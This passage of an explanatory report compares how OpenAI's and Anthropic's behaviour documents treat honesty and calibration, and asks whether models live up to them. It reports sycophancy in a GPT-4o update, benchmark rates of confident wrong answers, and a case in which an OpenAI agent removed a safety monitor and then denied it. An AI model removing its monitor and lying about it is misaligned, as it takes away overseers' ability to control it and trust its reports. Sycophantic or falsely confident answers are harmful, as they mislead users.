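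OpenAI's ranking of confident and hedged answers is hard to apply to this reply for a different reason. The ranking treats each answer as either right or wrong, but this reply contains perhaps a dozen correct statements and one false one. Before placing it at the bottom, a judge has to see that the false statement is the one that answers the user's question.

### How far the models follow the documents

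Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave and are not evidence of how the models do behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new version. OpenAI is testing new training methods to teach the five values and has promised to share the results.

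By February 2025, OpenAI had begun testing whether its models followed its written principles, and it announced early results on prompts written for each one. Two months later, it released the GPT-4o update through a process that included no test for sycophancy. General tests of adherence can therefore miss a specific rule that the next model breaks.

Individual failures also continue. Constantin notes that a week before the October revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The denial conflicts with being truthful about what the model does, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

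The AA-Omniscience results from autumn 2026 are a rough guide to how often models admit ignorance, although Artificial Analysis didn't design the test around either document. When GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 didn't answer a question correctly, each gave a wrong answer more than half the time. OpenAI's 2025 ranking puts declining above a wrong answer, and a wrong answer given with confidence would also fall short of the calibration Anthropic asks for.

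These rates don't prove that the models disregard the documents. A model can't predict which of its guesses will be wrong, and under either invented scoring, a guess with a 60% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. The test also doesn't record how confident each answer sounded, which would be needed to measure how well a model follows either company's standard.
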